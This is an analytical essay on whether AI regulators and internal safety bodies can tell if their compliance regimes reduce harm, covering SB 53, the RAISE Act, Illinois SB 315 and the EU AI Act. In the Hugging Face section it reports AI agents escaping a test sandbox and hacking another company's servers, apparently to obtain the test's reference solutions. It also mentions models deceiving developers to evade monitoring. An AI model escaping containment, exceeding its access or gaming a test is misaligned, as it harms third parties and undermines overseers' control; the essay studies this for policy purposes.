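# Whether AI regulators and internal safety bodies can tell if their compliance regimes work

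## What does it mean for a compliance regime to work?

A compliance regime is a set of requirements plus the checks and penalties meant to enforce them. Legislatures have created such regimes for banks, factories and hospitals, and more recently for the developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies also create their own. Several AI developers, for example, have a safety framework, which is a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Most requirements oblige someone to produce something, such as a document, a test result, an audit or an incident report. The aim is to reduce some harm, such as people being refused jobs because of their race. Officials and safety staff who say that their regime works may mean that they receive the required documents, or that the regime has reduced the harm. Evidence for one of these claims can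 provide no support for the other.

### From the requirement to the harm

One example is a requirement that employers using software to screen job applicants hire an outside auditor every year to test it for bias, and publish a summary of the result. New York City has a similar law. The auditor usually divides one group's pass rate by the pass rate of the group that does best. If the software passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that men and women pass at the same rate.

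The published audit is the regime's output, meaning what it produces directly. The behaviour change comes when somebody acts on the audit, perhaps by having the vendor retune the software or by giving the software up. The outcome is the change in harm, measured here by how many applicants employers still turn away because of their sex or race. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, describe the same chain for pollution rules. They note that a new enforcement drive may increase the number of cases an agency brings, but an evaluator still has to ask whether pollution fell.

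Each link can hold while the next one fails. The employer may commission the audit on time, post the summary on a page that nobody reads and go on using the software as before. Or it may have the software changed without any effect on who gets hired. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software passes 400 men and 300 women, and hiring managers hire one in ten of each, or 40 men and 30 women. The vendor then retunes the software to pass 400 women as well as 400 men, which raises the ratio from 0.75 to 1. The next audit is clean and the employer has done more than the law required, but the managers still hire 40 men and 30 women.

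The number of links between a rule and its intended outcome depends on where the rule applies. The Penn Program on Regulation's *Listening · Learning · Leading* (2015), a study of what makes a regulator excellent, describes four stages, using air pollution as an example. A factory's managers gather information and plan; they install a scrubber or switch to a cleaner fuel; sulphur dioxide levels fall; fewer people suffer from asthma. A regulator can write a rule for any of the first three stages by requiring a plan, a scrubber or an emissions limit. The bias audit applies at the planning stage. It requires the employer to find something out and, in its simplest form, nothing more. A duty to publish a safety framework is similar. Such rules have the advantage of letting companies use their own knowledge to find a cheap remedy, but everything after the planning stage then depends on choices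 the rule does not dictate.

### What to measure

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who has written about this problem for two decades, separates measures of a regulator's activities (rules adopted, money and staff deployed) from measures of behaviour (whether companies comply) and measures of outcomes (whether the underlying problem has changed). In a 2012 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), quoted in Weiser (2017), he writes that regulation "seeks to change behavior to produce desired outcomes". He therefore argues, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, that indicators should focus whenever possible on the ultimate problem that the rule addresses. In *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese 2015), he writes that a regulator's qualities and actions matter too, but because of the outcomes they help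 to bring about.

For the hiring rule, the number of published audits is a measure of the regime's activity, and the number of employers that changed their software is a measure of behaviour. An outcome measure would compare how often employers hire men and women who are equally suited to the job. That comparison requires data on applicants' qualifications and final hiring decisions, which an audit of the software does not have to include.

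Evaluators often have to measure a proxy instead of the harm itself, and they need separate evidence that the proxy tracks the harm. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of toxic chemicals, whose health effects depend on geography and on people's age, activity and prior health. An evaluator may have to measure emissions instead, which are a fair proxy to the extent that separate research has tied exposure to illness. The ratio in a bias audit is also a proxy, and in the invented example it rose from 0.75 to a perfect score while the number of women hired did not change.

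Governments often judge a rule without having arranged to collect any such evidence. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* describes any new rule as an experiment, yet reports that less than half of its member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Without these, governments are left with the data the regime produces anyway, which tends to be a count of filings. Filings are easy to count, but the Penn Program on Regulation warns regulators against measuring simply what is easy to measure.

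"Works" can also have a stricter meaning. Coglianese's essay distinguishes a rule's impact from its cost-effectiveness (the cost per unit of impact) and its net benefits (all its good effects minus all its bad ones). He generally prefers net benefits when evaluators can express the effects in money. A bias audit that prevents a few wrongful rejections at great expense would have an impact, but its net benefits might be negative. All three measures require an estimate of what the rule changed.

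### The counterfactual

Suppose that the officials do have good figures on the harm, and that the figures improve after the rule takes effect. They still do not know that the rule was responsible. The effect of a regime is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it:

effect = harm without the regime − harm with the regime

Only one of those two quantities can be measured. Bennear and Coglianese illustrate the problem with a science-fiction example in which the ideal researcher regulates a county, records the pollution, then travels back in time and replays the same years without the regulation. Real evaluators have to estimate the unmeasured quantity from other evidence.

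Outcomes can improve under a regime for reasons that have little to do with its rules. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labelled some counties "non-attainment" for sulphur dioxide and applied stricter rules there. Concentrations then fell faster in those counties than in the rest. The economist Michael Greenstone examined nearly twenty years of data in a 2004 study, which Bennear and Coglianese recount. He adjusted for other possible causes of the fall, including income, employment and population, and matched counties by how likely they had been to receive the label. After these adjustments, the decrease linked to the stricter rules was small and generally not statistically significant. The finding doesn't cover the effects of the rest of the Act. Sulphur dioxide was a good measure and the air had become cleaner, but an agency that only compared the trends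 would have wrongly credited its stricter rules for the faster fall.

Hiring can also become fairer for reasons other than the rule. A labour shortage could push employers to take applicants they used to reject, or a well-publicised lawsuit could scare them into hiring more fairly. A common way to separate such influences from the rule's effect is to compare changes in two places. Suppose the ratio of women's to men's hiring rates rises from 0.75 to 0.85 in a city that has introduced bias audits, and over the same period from 0.74 to 0.82 in a similar city that has not. The first city's gain is 0.10, but 0.08 of it probably would have happened anyway, which leaves an estimated effect of 0.02. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the ratio would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the rule, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

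By the same arithmetic, a regime can look bad and still work. If discrimination grows everywhere because more employers buy crude software, but grows more slowly where audits are compulsory, then the audits are keeping harm below what it would otherwise be.

Random assignment gives the most reliable answer, since chance tends to spread other influences evenly between the two groups. Regulators can use it but rarely do. *Learning What Works in Regulation*, by Coglianese and Todd Rubin in The Regulatory Review, describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission tested its "uptick rule", a 1930s restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). In 2004 the commission picked 1,000 firms at random from a broad share index and lifted the rule for them. The experiment did not show that the rule made markets substantially more efficient, and the commission repealed it. Coglianese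 and Rubin recommend that regulators plan for this sort of learning before a rule starts, by stating how much they expect it to reduce harm, by when, and compared with whom.

Voluntary schemes are harder to evaluate. Bennear and Coglianese observe that managers with a strong personal commitment to the environment may be more likely to join a voluntary programme, and that their plants would probably have been cleaner than others even without it. An evaluator cannot observe that commitment and so credits the programme with the difference. The same problem arises when AI companies voluntarily adopt strict safety policies.

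Coglianese quotes Malcolm Sparrow, a scholar of regulatory practice, who writes that agencies "should not feel obligated to prove causality". Coglianese concedes that causal studies are difficult and that no agency could run one for everything it does. He sees the practical question as which effects to study, when and how often. Sparrow's position seems reasonable for an agency that uses several tools at once on a specific local problem, sees it shrink and moves on to the next. It is much weaker for a permanent and costly requirement, and weaker still when other governments are copying that requirement because of its reputation.

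### Three ways to fail

A regime can fail to reduce the harm in three ways. People may not follow the rule, as when the employer decides that its software falls outside the legal definition and commissions no audit. They may follow it only on paper, as when the auditor tests a version of the software that the employer does not use. Or they may follow it fully and in good faith without reducing the harm, as in the example of the retuned software.

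Organisation scholars use the term decoupling for the gap between what an organisation professes and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from another, between means and ends. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy has little connection with the goal. They consider this form both more prevalent and more consequential as organisations face growing pressure to align their practices with their policies in more and more areas. Their evidence is a review of existing research, which gives a reason to look for the pattern in AI regimes but does not show how common it is there.

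Bromley and Powell expect three consequences when organisations monitor and evaluate their work even though it is unclear how their activities relate to their goals: internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the core goals. For example, an employer's personnel department might appoint an audit manager, revise the audit template every spring and buy a system to store the reports. Everyone involved would be doing real work on fairness, but the money might have paid for better training for interviewers.

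Researchers have also applied the idea to private regulation. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss a paper by Frank Wijen that applies the distinction to social and environmental standards. Its subtitle includes the phrase "trading off compliance and achievement", which suggests not only that compliance can fall short, but that pressing for more of it may reduce what the standards achieve.

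Officials need to know which fault they face because the remedies differ. Inspections and fines can deal with employers who ignore the rule. Paper compliance calls for closer checks on the audits, or for the regulator to test the software directly. If the fault is means–ends decoupling, stricter enforcement only adds cost, and the rule itself has to change. A regulator that finds a current audit at 95 per cent of employers has ruled out widespread disobedience, but it has learned little about the quality of the audits and nothing about discrimination. A low figure can also mislead, because officials may blame poor results on poor compliance and spend years enforcing a requirement that would have achieved nothing even if everyone had obeyed it.

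### Who has to judge

Coglianese writes that one choice in any assessment is whether the regulator should do the measuring itself or rely on a third party. A public regulator, a state auditor or a company's internal safety body usually judges whether an AI regime works, and they look at different parts of the chain.

A public regulator normally sees what companies have to submit or publish, what its inspectors find and what people complain about. Under the hiring rule, that would mean audit summaries and probably few complaints, because applicants rejected by software seldom learn why. In *Summary Report*, an account of a workshop of about forty regulatory experts and practitioners, Coglianese and Shapiro (2015) write that regulators will rarely if ever know as much about a business as its own managers and employees do. One participant complained that overconfidence among regulators is very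 common. A regulator also works within a mandate it did not choose, so it can do its job well even if the regime does not work. Critics have called the EPA's air quality standards inefficient, for example, but Coglianese notes that the law forbids the agency to consider costs when it sets them.

A state auditor is a public office that examines whether government agencies do what the law requires and spend their money properly. It normally works from the regulator's own records, such as complaint logs, inspection files and written procedures. It can repeat a sample of the regulator's checks to find out whether the regulator missed violations, so it is well placed to discover that companies are ignoring a rule. But it can rarely tell from those records whether the rule would reduce harm if companies obeyed it, unless the regulator has been collecting data on the harm.

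An internal safety body is the staff, officer or committee inside an AI company that runs its safety policy and judges whether the company meets it. This body has the closest view of behaviour, because it can read a model's pre-release test results, examine internal incident logs and question the engineers. The Penn Program on Regulation notes that companies understand their own operations better than a regulator can, but that their incentives do not fully match the public interest. An internal safety body shares both that knowledge and those incentives. It also sees only one company. It may never learn of harm among the customers of the company's customers, and it cannot compare the company with an identical one that lacks the policy.

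## What do AI laws require anyone to measure?

By late 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones, and the European Union was bringing its much broader AI Act into force in stages. These laws require companies to write down how they manage risk and to report some of what goes wrong. Most of what officials receive is output, some is evidence of how companies behave, and a small part concerns harm. The California law does not require anyone to find out whether it has reduced harm. The EU Act includes a general duty to evaluate the law but sets no measure of success.

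### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The law targets catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its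 developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties took part. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that these disclosures have no prescribed standard and that developers only explain whether and how they manage the risk. A reader can therefore compare a company's conduct with its own promises, but comparing two companies is harder because they may have tested for different things.

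Some of the reporting is confidential. Every three months a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models, meaning the company's use of them in its own work. The developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The state portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page takes these summaries and also reports of "critical safety incidents", which members of the public can file too. The law defines such an incident as any of the following:

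- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

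The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to state how heavily it was using the model at the time, so officials could count incidents but not work out a rate.

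Every kind of incident on this list except deception requires that someone has already been harmed. Reports of those harms measure outcomes, but only the most serious ones. Deception is a leading indicator, something measurable that tends to change before the harm does.

The state also has reporting duties. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates up to 2038 and no filings yet. The attorney general must report each year on whistleblower disclosures. The California Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" each year, but its recommendations cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier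 developer". They do not cover the definition of a critical safety incident or whether catastrophic risk has fallen.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception seems sensible, since companies would otherwise have reason to publish as little as possible. But it means a company's statements can overrate its safeguards without breaking this rule, as long as the mistake is honest and reasonable.

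### The Hugging Face incident

An event in July 2026 showed how much the incident definition leaves out. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and its investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions.

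Hugging Face and OpenAI made the attack public themselves. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, only the deception clause of the statutory definition could apply, and it is far from clear that it does. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

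If the state's first annual report shows no incident for July 2026, it will be correct under the statute but will omit one of that year's best-known losses of control over an AI system. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which counts the theft of model weights if it damages property, but that would not have covered the attack either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, earlier wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Wiener thinks the governor should have chosen that one, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

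### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern with a shorter deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI governance frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the limit for reporting an incident as 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. These duties begin in January 2027, so New York has no record to judge yet.

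Illinois went further with SB 315. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the law's definitions and duties are nearly identical to those in California and New York, but it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit. Legislators in both of those states considered a similar requirement and dropped it. An auditor who only confirms that a framework exists and covers the right topics would be checking an output, while one who compares test logs and release decisions with the framework would learn about the company's behaviour. Neither check would show that a company that follows its framework is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

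*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, makes a reasonable case for mandating transparency first, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws evidently think more is necessary. In September, they called on the leading companies to negotiate a joint safety framework and have third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

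### The EU AI Act

The EU Act covers far more than catastrophes. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The stated purpose is to let the provider check that the system still complies with the Act. For a hiring tool, the data might include error rates for men and women, which would be useful for studying discrimination, but the provider does not have to send them to a regulator routinely.

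Serious incidents do go to a regulator. Article 3 defines them as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. This requirement is much closer to an outcome measure than anything in the state laws because it covers ordinary harms. However, it captures only harms that somebody notices and connects to the system. That is easy enough when a machine injures a worker, but a hiring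 tool's bias may show up only in a comparison of thousands of applications.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Providers of those that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also give the office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. CSIS judges that the EU's rules cover a broader range of models, risks and harms than those of any US state.

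Article 112, the Act's review clause, sets several timetables. Every year the Commission considers whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether other parts of the Act need amending. That report must cover in particular the regulators' resources, the penalties imposed, the state of technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. By August 2029, and then every four years, the Commission must report on the "evaluation and review" of the whole Act.

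None of the items listed for the 2028 report measures harm. If the Commission proposes amendments, it has to consider how AI systems affect health, safety and fundamental rights, but that is not the same as considering the effect of the Act. The general evaluation due in 2029 could be broader, because the Commission's own guidelines direct staff to examine whether a law has been effective. Officials could use it to ask whether the Act has reduced harm, though Article 112 does not require them to collect a baseline first.

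The main reporting duties, classified by what a regulator could learn from them, are these:

| Law | What someone must produce | Recipient and timing | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Public; yearly review, changes within 30 days | Output |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Public; with each new or substantially changed model | Output, with some evidence of behaviour |
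| SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES; every three months or on the company's own schedule | Output, with some evidence of behaviour |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Cal OES; 15 days | Outcome; leading indicator for deception |
| SB 53 | Annual incident report by the state | Legislature and governor; from January 2027 | Outcome, for qualifying incidents only |
| SB 53 | Annual report on whistleblower disclosures | Legislature and governor; from January 2027 | Behaviour |
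| SB 53 | Annual review of definitions | Legislature; from January 2027 | Output |
| New York | Safety framework | Public | Output |
| New York | Incident report | State; 72 hours | Outcome, for severe incidents |
| Illinois | Safety framework and independent audit | Framework public | Output; behaviour if the auditor checks practice |
| EU Act | Monitoring of high-risk systems | Provider keeps the data; continuous | Behaviour |
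| EU Act | Serious-incident report, high-risk systems | National authority; two to 15 days | Outcome |
| EU code | Safety framework and model reports | AI Office; around release, with updates | Output, with some evidence of behaviour |
| EU code | Serious-incident report, general-purpose models | AI Office; two to 15 days | Outcome |
| EU Act | Commission reviews | Parliament and Council; from 2028 and 2029, every four years | Mostly output; outcome possible in 2029 |

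### Laws as a source of evidence

Someone defending SB 53 could answer that it is meant to inform later laws, and that it is too early to judge it by the harm it prevents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops this view. Governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and by giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

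For this to work, they argue, California has to settle which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should triage information about incidents. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, no outsider can tell whether the company kept its word. They also want more people who can test models and assess companies, enough information about serious incidents to reach the government, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect further laws to follow.

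As a law meant to generate evidence, SB 53 should be judged by whether officials learn things they would not otherwise have known and make better decisions as a result. According to the legislature's own findings, the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made frameworks compulsory and enforceable, but counting them would overstate what it added. The quarterly risk summaries are more likely to provide new information, but they are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cal OES has learned anything from them.

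Evidence about AI risk is also different from evidence about the law's effects. For example, a risk summary might describe a model that has become better at evading its developer's monitoring. Legislators would want to know that, but they could not infer from it whether the duty to write summaries had made the developer any more careful.

*Trust but Verify* gives informed guidance on running such a law but does not try to estimate its effects. Its contributors are also close to the subject. The Carnegie Endowment discloses that one has since moved to Cal OES and another to the AI developer Anthropic, and that a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

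Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He was plainly right, since the law had been in force for only a month. He also took opposition from OpenAI and similar companies as a sign that the law was "actually doing something". It may have been, but companies have reason to oppose a costly rule whether or not it reduces risk.

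### Staff and enforcement

Officials also need staff to read the information they receive. The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work covers research and industrial policy as well as supervision. National authorities handle most high-risk systems. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to assess.

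The high-risk duties have been delayed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several of them. The Commission had proposed deadlines as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Under those deadlines, the review due in August 2028 would have at most eight months of incident reports on hiring software and none on AI in medical devices.

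In California, enforcement depends heavily on outsiders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this. The episode counts in favour of compulsory frameworks, because the watchdog could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published commitment.

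The state's largest case so far arose from the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Press accounts of the suit mention no penalty under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation and which only the attorney general can enforce.

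According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned more about how often such incidents occur from one investigation than the public had learned from the company's disclosures.

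### How unusual is this?

Most OECD countries design their rules without a plan for measuring the effects, so AI laws are not unusual in lacking one. The EU is doing better than many governments in this respect, because it must evaluate its AI Act by a set date.

Governments have trouble confirming even that officials carried out a rule. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University searched public records for evidence that US federal agencies had met 45 legal requirements on AI, and could verify fewer than 40 per cent (cited in Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing the evidence, but an outsider would have struggled to establish whether they had done the work, let alone whether it had any effect on harm.

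Scorecards that compare countries' AI rules grade the text of those rules, so they do not fill the gap. Prabhakar and colleagues assess seven countries and the EU, tying each score to the provision that supports it. They ask whether the rules cover serious risks, what protections people have, and whether the responsible institutions can carry out their commitments. They say that the scores cover what policy provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement success or outcomes. A scorecard like this can reveal weaknesses in the rules, such as a duty that no agency has the power to enforce. It does not measure whether companies obey the rules, whether they would have behaved the same way without them, or whether fewer people get hurt.

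Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 governance documents from 19 US states, asking of each who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct a mistake. In North Carolina, their main case, requirements that make the state's own AI systems visible to officials are already in effect, but AI-specific ways to challenge a decision are still advisory. They warn that inventories and published plans may build public trust before those ways to challenge decisions exist. Their method needs no outcome data, so it can be used while a policy is still taking shape. But a state could answer all four questions well without reducing any harm, and a grade based on the wording of SB 53, for example, would have been the same before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

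## Why might officials sincerely believe in a failing regime?

Officials who receive filings but hardly any data on harm still have to form an opinion of the regime they run. They can make a sincere misjudgement, which is a false belief, held in good faith, that the regime is achieving its aim. For example, the head of the office that enforces the hiring rule might tell the city council that bias audits have made hiring fairer, and believe it, while employers still turn away as many women as before.

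The same statement could have other explanations. She may be lying, knowing that the audits have changed nothing. She may be protecting employers, perhaps because she hopes to work for one. Scholars call this capture, meaning that an agency serves the industry it oversees. Or she may be indifferent, repeating a line from last year's report without having a real opinion.

The official tells the council the same thing whether she is lying, captured, indifferent or sincere, so an investigator needs other evidence. Private emails that contradict her public statements suggest she is lying. If employers have captured her office, it should favour them in many decisions, including exemptions and fines. An indifferent official won't have asked for hiring data, or read it when it came. A sincere one has often given something up by acting on her belief, for example by moving staff to other work because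 the problem seemed solved. Her treatment of contrary evidence is less revealing, since honest people explain it away too. The categories also overlap, because an official who spends years among employers may honestly come to see hiring as they do.

Sincere error needs a different remedy from dishonesty, capture or indifference. Penalties for false statements deter liars, limits on later employment reduce capture, and a manager can replace an indifferent official or give her a reason to care. An honest official with a wrong belief would pass every integrity check, so she needs evidence about hiring that comes from neither the employers nor her own office.

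### How the belief forms

The office that enforces the hiring rule receives audit summaries every week and almost never meets a woman the software rejected. If the share of employers with a current audit rises from 40 to 95 per cent, the staff see progress in their files. Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, contrast regulators with businesses. A company that misjudges its customers soon learns of it from its sales and profits. A regulator's decision may spend years in rulemaking and court appeals, and agencies seldom measure its effect on the public. Agency heads also serve short terms, so failures are hard to trace to any one of them.

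Much of what the office knows comes from employers, who hire the auditor, supply the data and describe how they use the software. This information can mislead even when it is true. An employer that sincerely believes its software is fair passes that belief on with its figures, and an office that hears it from 500 employers may count it as 500 separate pieces of evidence.

The people who built the rule are also likely to read mixed evidence in its favour, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Cooper and Kovacic argue that a public statement can entrench this bias, because a regulator who has taken a position will want later cases to confirm her first judgement. Suppose the hiring ratio improves in retail and worsens in finance. The official who drafted the rule may conclude that it works and that finance needs tighter enforcement. Someone who had opposed it could conclude that retailers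 were short of staff, which also fits the figures. Cooper and Kovacic suggest assigning some staff to argue the opposite case, so that two biases compete.

Budgets and reputations both give officials a reason to believe that their regime works. An office that reports success gives the council a reason to renew its funding. Even if staff never lie, they may ask fewer questions about a result that pleases everyone. Internal safety bodies at AI companies such as Anthropic have a similar problem, since a finding that a model is too risky could delay its release. But an agency that wants wider powers has a reason to dwell on what is going wrong.

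Critics could correct the error, but officials often have reason to distrust them. Employers who call the audits useless would save money if the city dropped them, and campaigners who call the audits weak want a stricter law. Officials can easily attribute each complaint to its motive and never examine its content. Scott Wiener came close to doing this when he took companies' opposition to SB 53 as a sign that the law was doing something.

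### A model of a biased regulator

Cooper and Kovacic, who wrote part of their paper while working at the US Federal Trade Commission, put several of these pressures into a simple model. A regulator chooses a policy somewhere on a line. At one end is the policy that is best for society in the long run. At the other is the one that wins most support for the politicians who oversee her, which they assume to be whatever produces quick, visible outputs. She cares about both, so she chooses a weighted average:

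chosen policy = [θ × best policy + (1 − θ) × φ × popular policy] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × φ]

Here θ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight she gives to long-run welfare, and φ is how strongly the politicians can reward or punish her. She has to estimate where the best policy lies, and the model assumes that mental shortcuts and short-sightedness shift her estimate towards the popular end.

Suppose the best policy is at 2, the popular one is at 10, and φ is 1. A regulator with a θ of 0.8 and an accurate estimate of the best policy chooses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6. If she wrongly thinks the best policy is at 4, she chooses 5.2. A more ambitious colleague with an accurate estimate and a θ of 0.6 also chooses 5.2. Anyone who sees only the policy cannot tell whether it came from an honest mistake or from ambition, and Cooper and Kovacic acknowledge that their model cannot separate the two.

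Political overseers may also favor officials whose sincere biases happen to suit them. A regulator who considers herself independent but overrates cases that make headlines will please her overseers by accident, and so get support that an unbiased colleague with the same motives would miss. By this argument, agencies should contain more people with such biases than chance would produce.

All of this is theory, without data on actual regulators. Cooper and Kovacic concede that their assumption about the direction of bias risks making the model a tautology, but they consider the opposite assumption less realistic. The model describes agency heads who approve interventions, so it fits a commissioner better than a career analyst. It also assumes that the popular policy is the more interventionist one. That assumption is plausible for price-gouging laws, one of their examples, but politicians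 can also reward a regulator for leaving companies alone.

### Experiments on reading evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how people in and around government change their minds. They recruited 400 participants through workshops and at the Washington headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff, not elected politicians. The others were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

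In the main experiment, participants considered a programme of school meals or of cash payments to families, in a place where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled in school. They spread probabilities over its possible effects on enrolment. Then they saw the results of two hypothetical studies, which the researchers had set at random to be better or worse than the participant's own prediction. The results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Finally, participants gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person had moved:

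new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

A k of 0 means that the person ignored the study, and a k of 1 that they adopted its result. Someone who expected a gain of 3 percentage points, saw a result of 5 and moved to 4 has a k of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence, gives the correct value:

k = variance of prior belief ÷ (variance of prior belief + variance of study result)

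A person should change their belief more if they were unsure to begin with or if a study is precise. Whether the news is good or bad should make no difference.

Good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved more than halfway to the new result. In the version of the test that allowed for error in people's answers, k was 0.17 higher after good news than after bad. Vivalt and Coville call this asymmetric optimism. Four of their six tests of it were statistically significant. The other two excluded values of k outside the range from 0 to 1, which were nearly half of the estimates. Having so many values outside the expected range suggests that the measurements were noisy, but the effect was in the same direction in all six tests.

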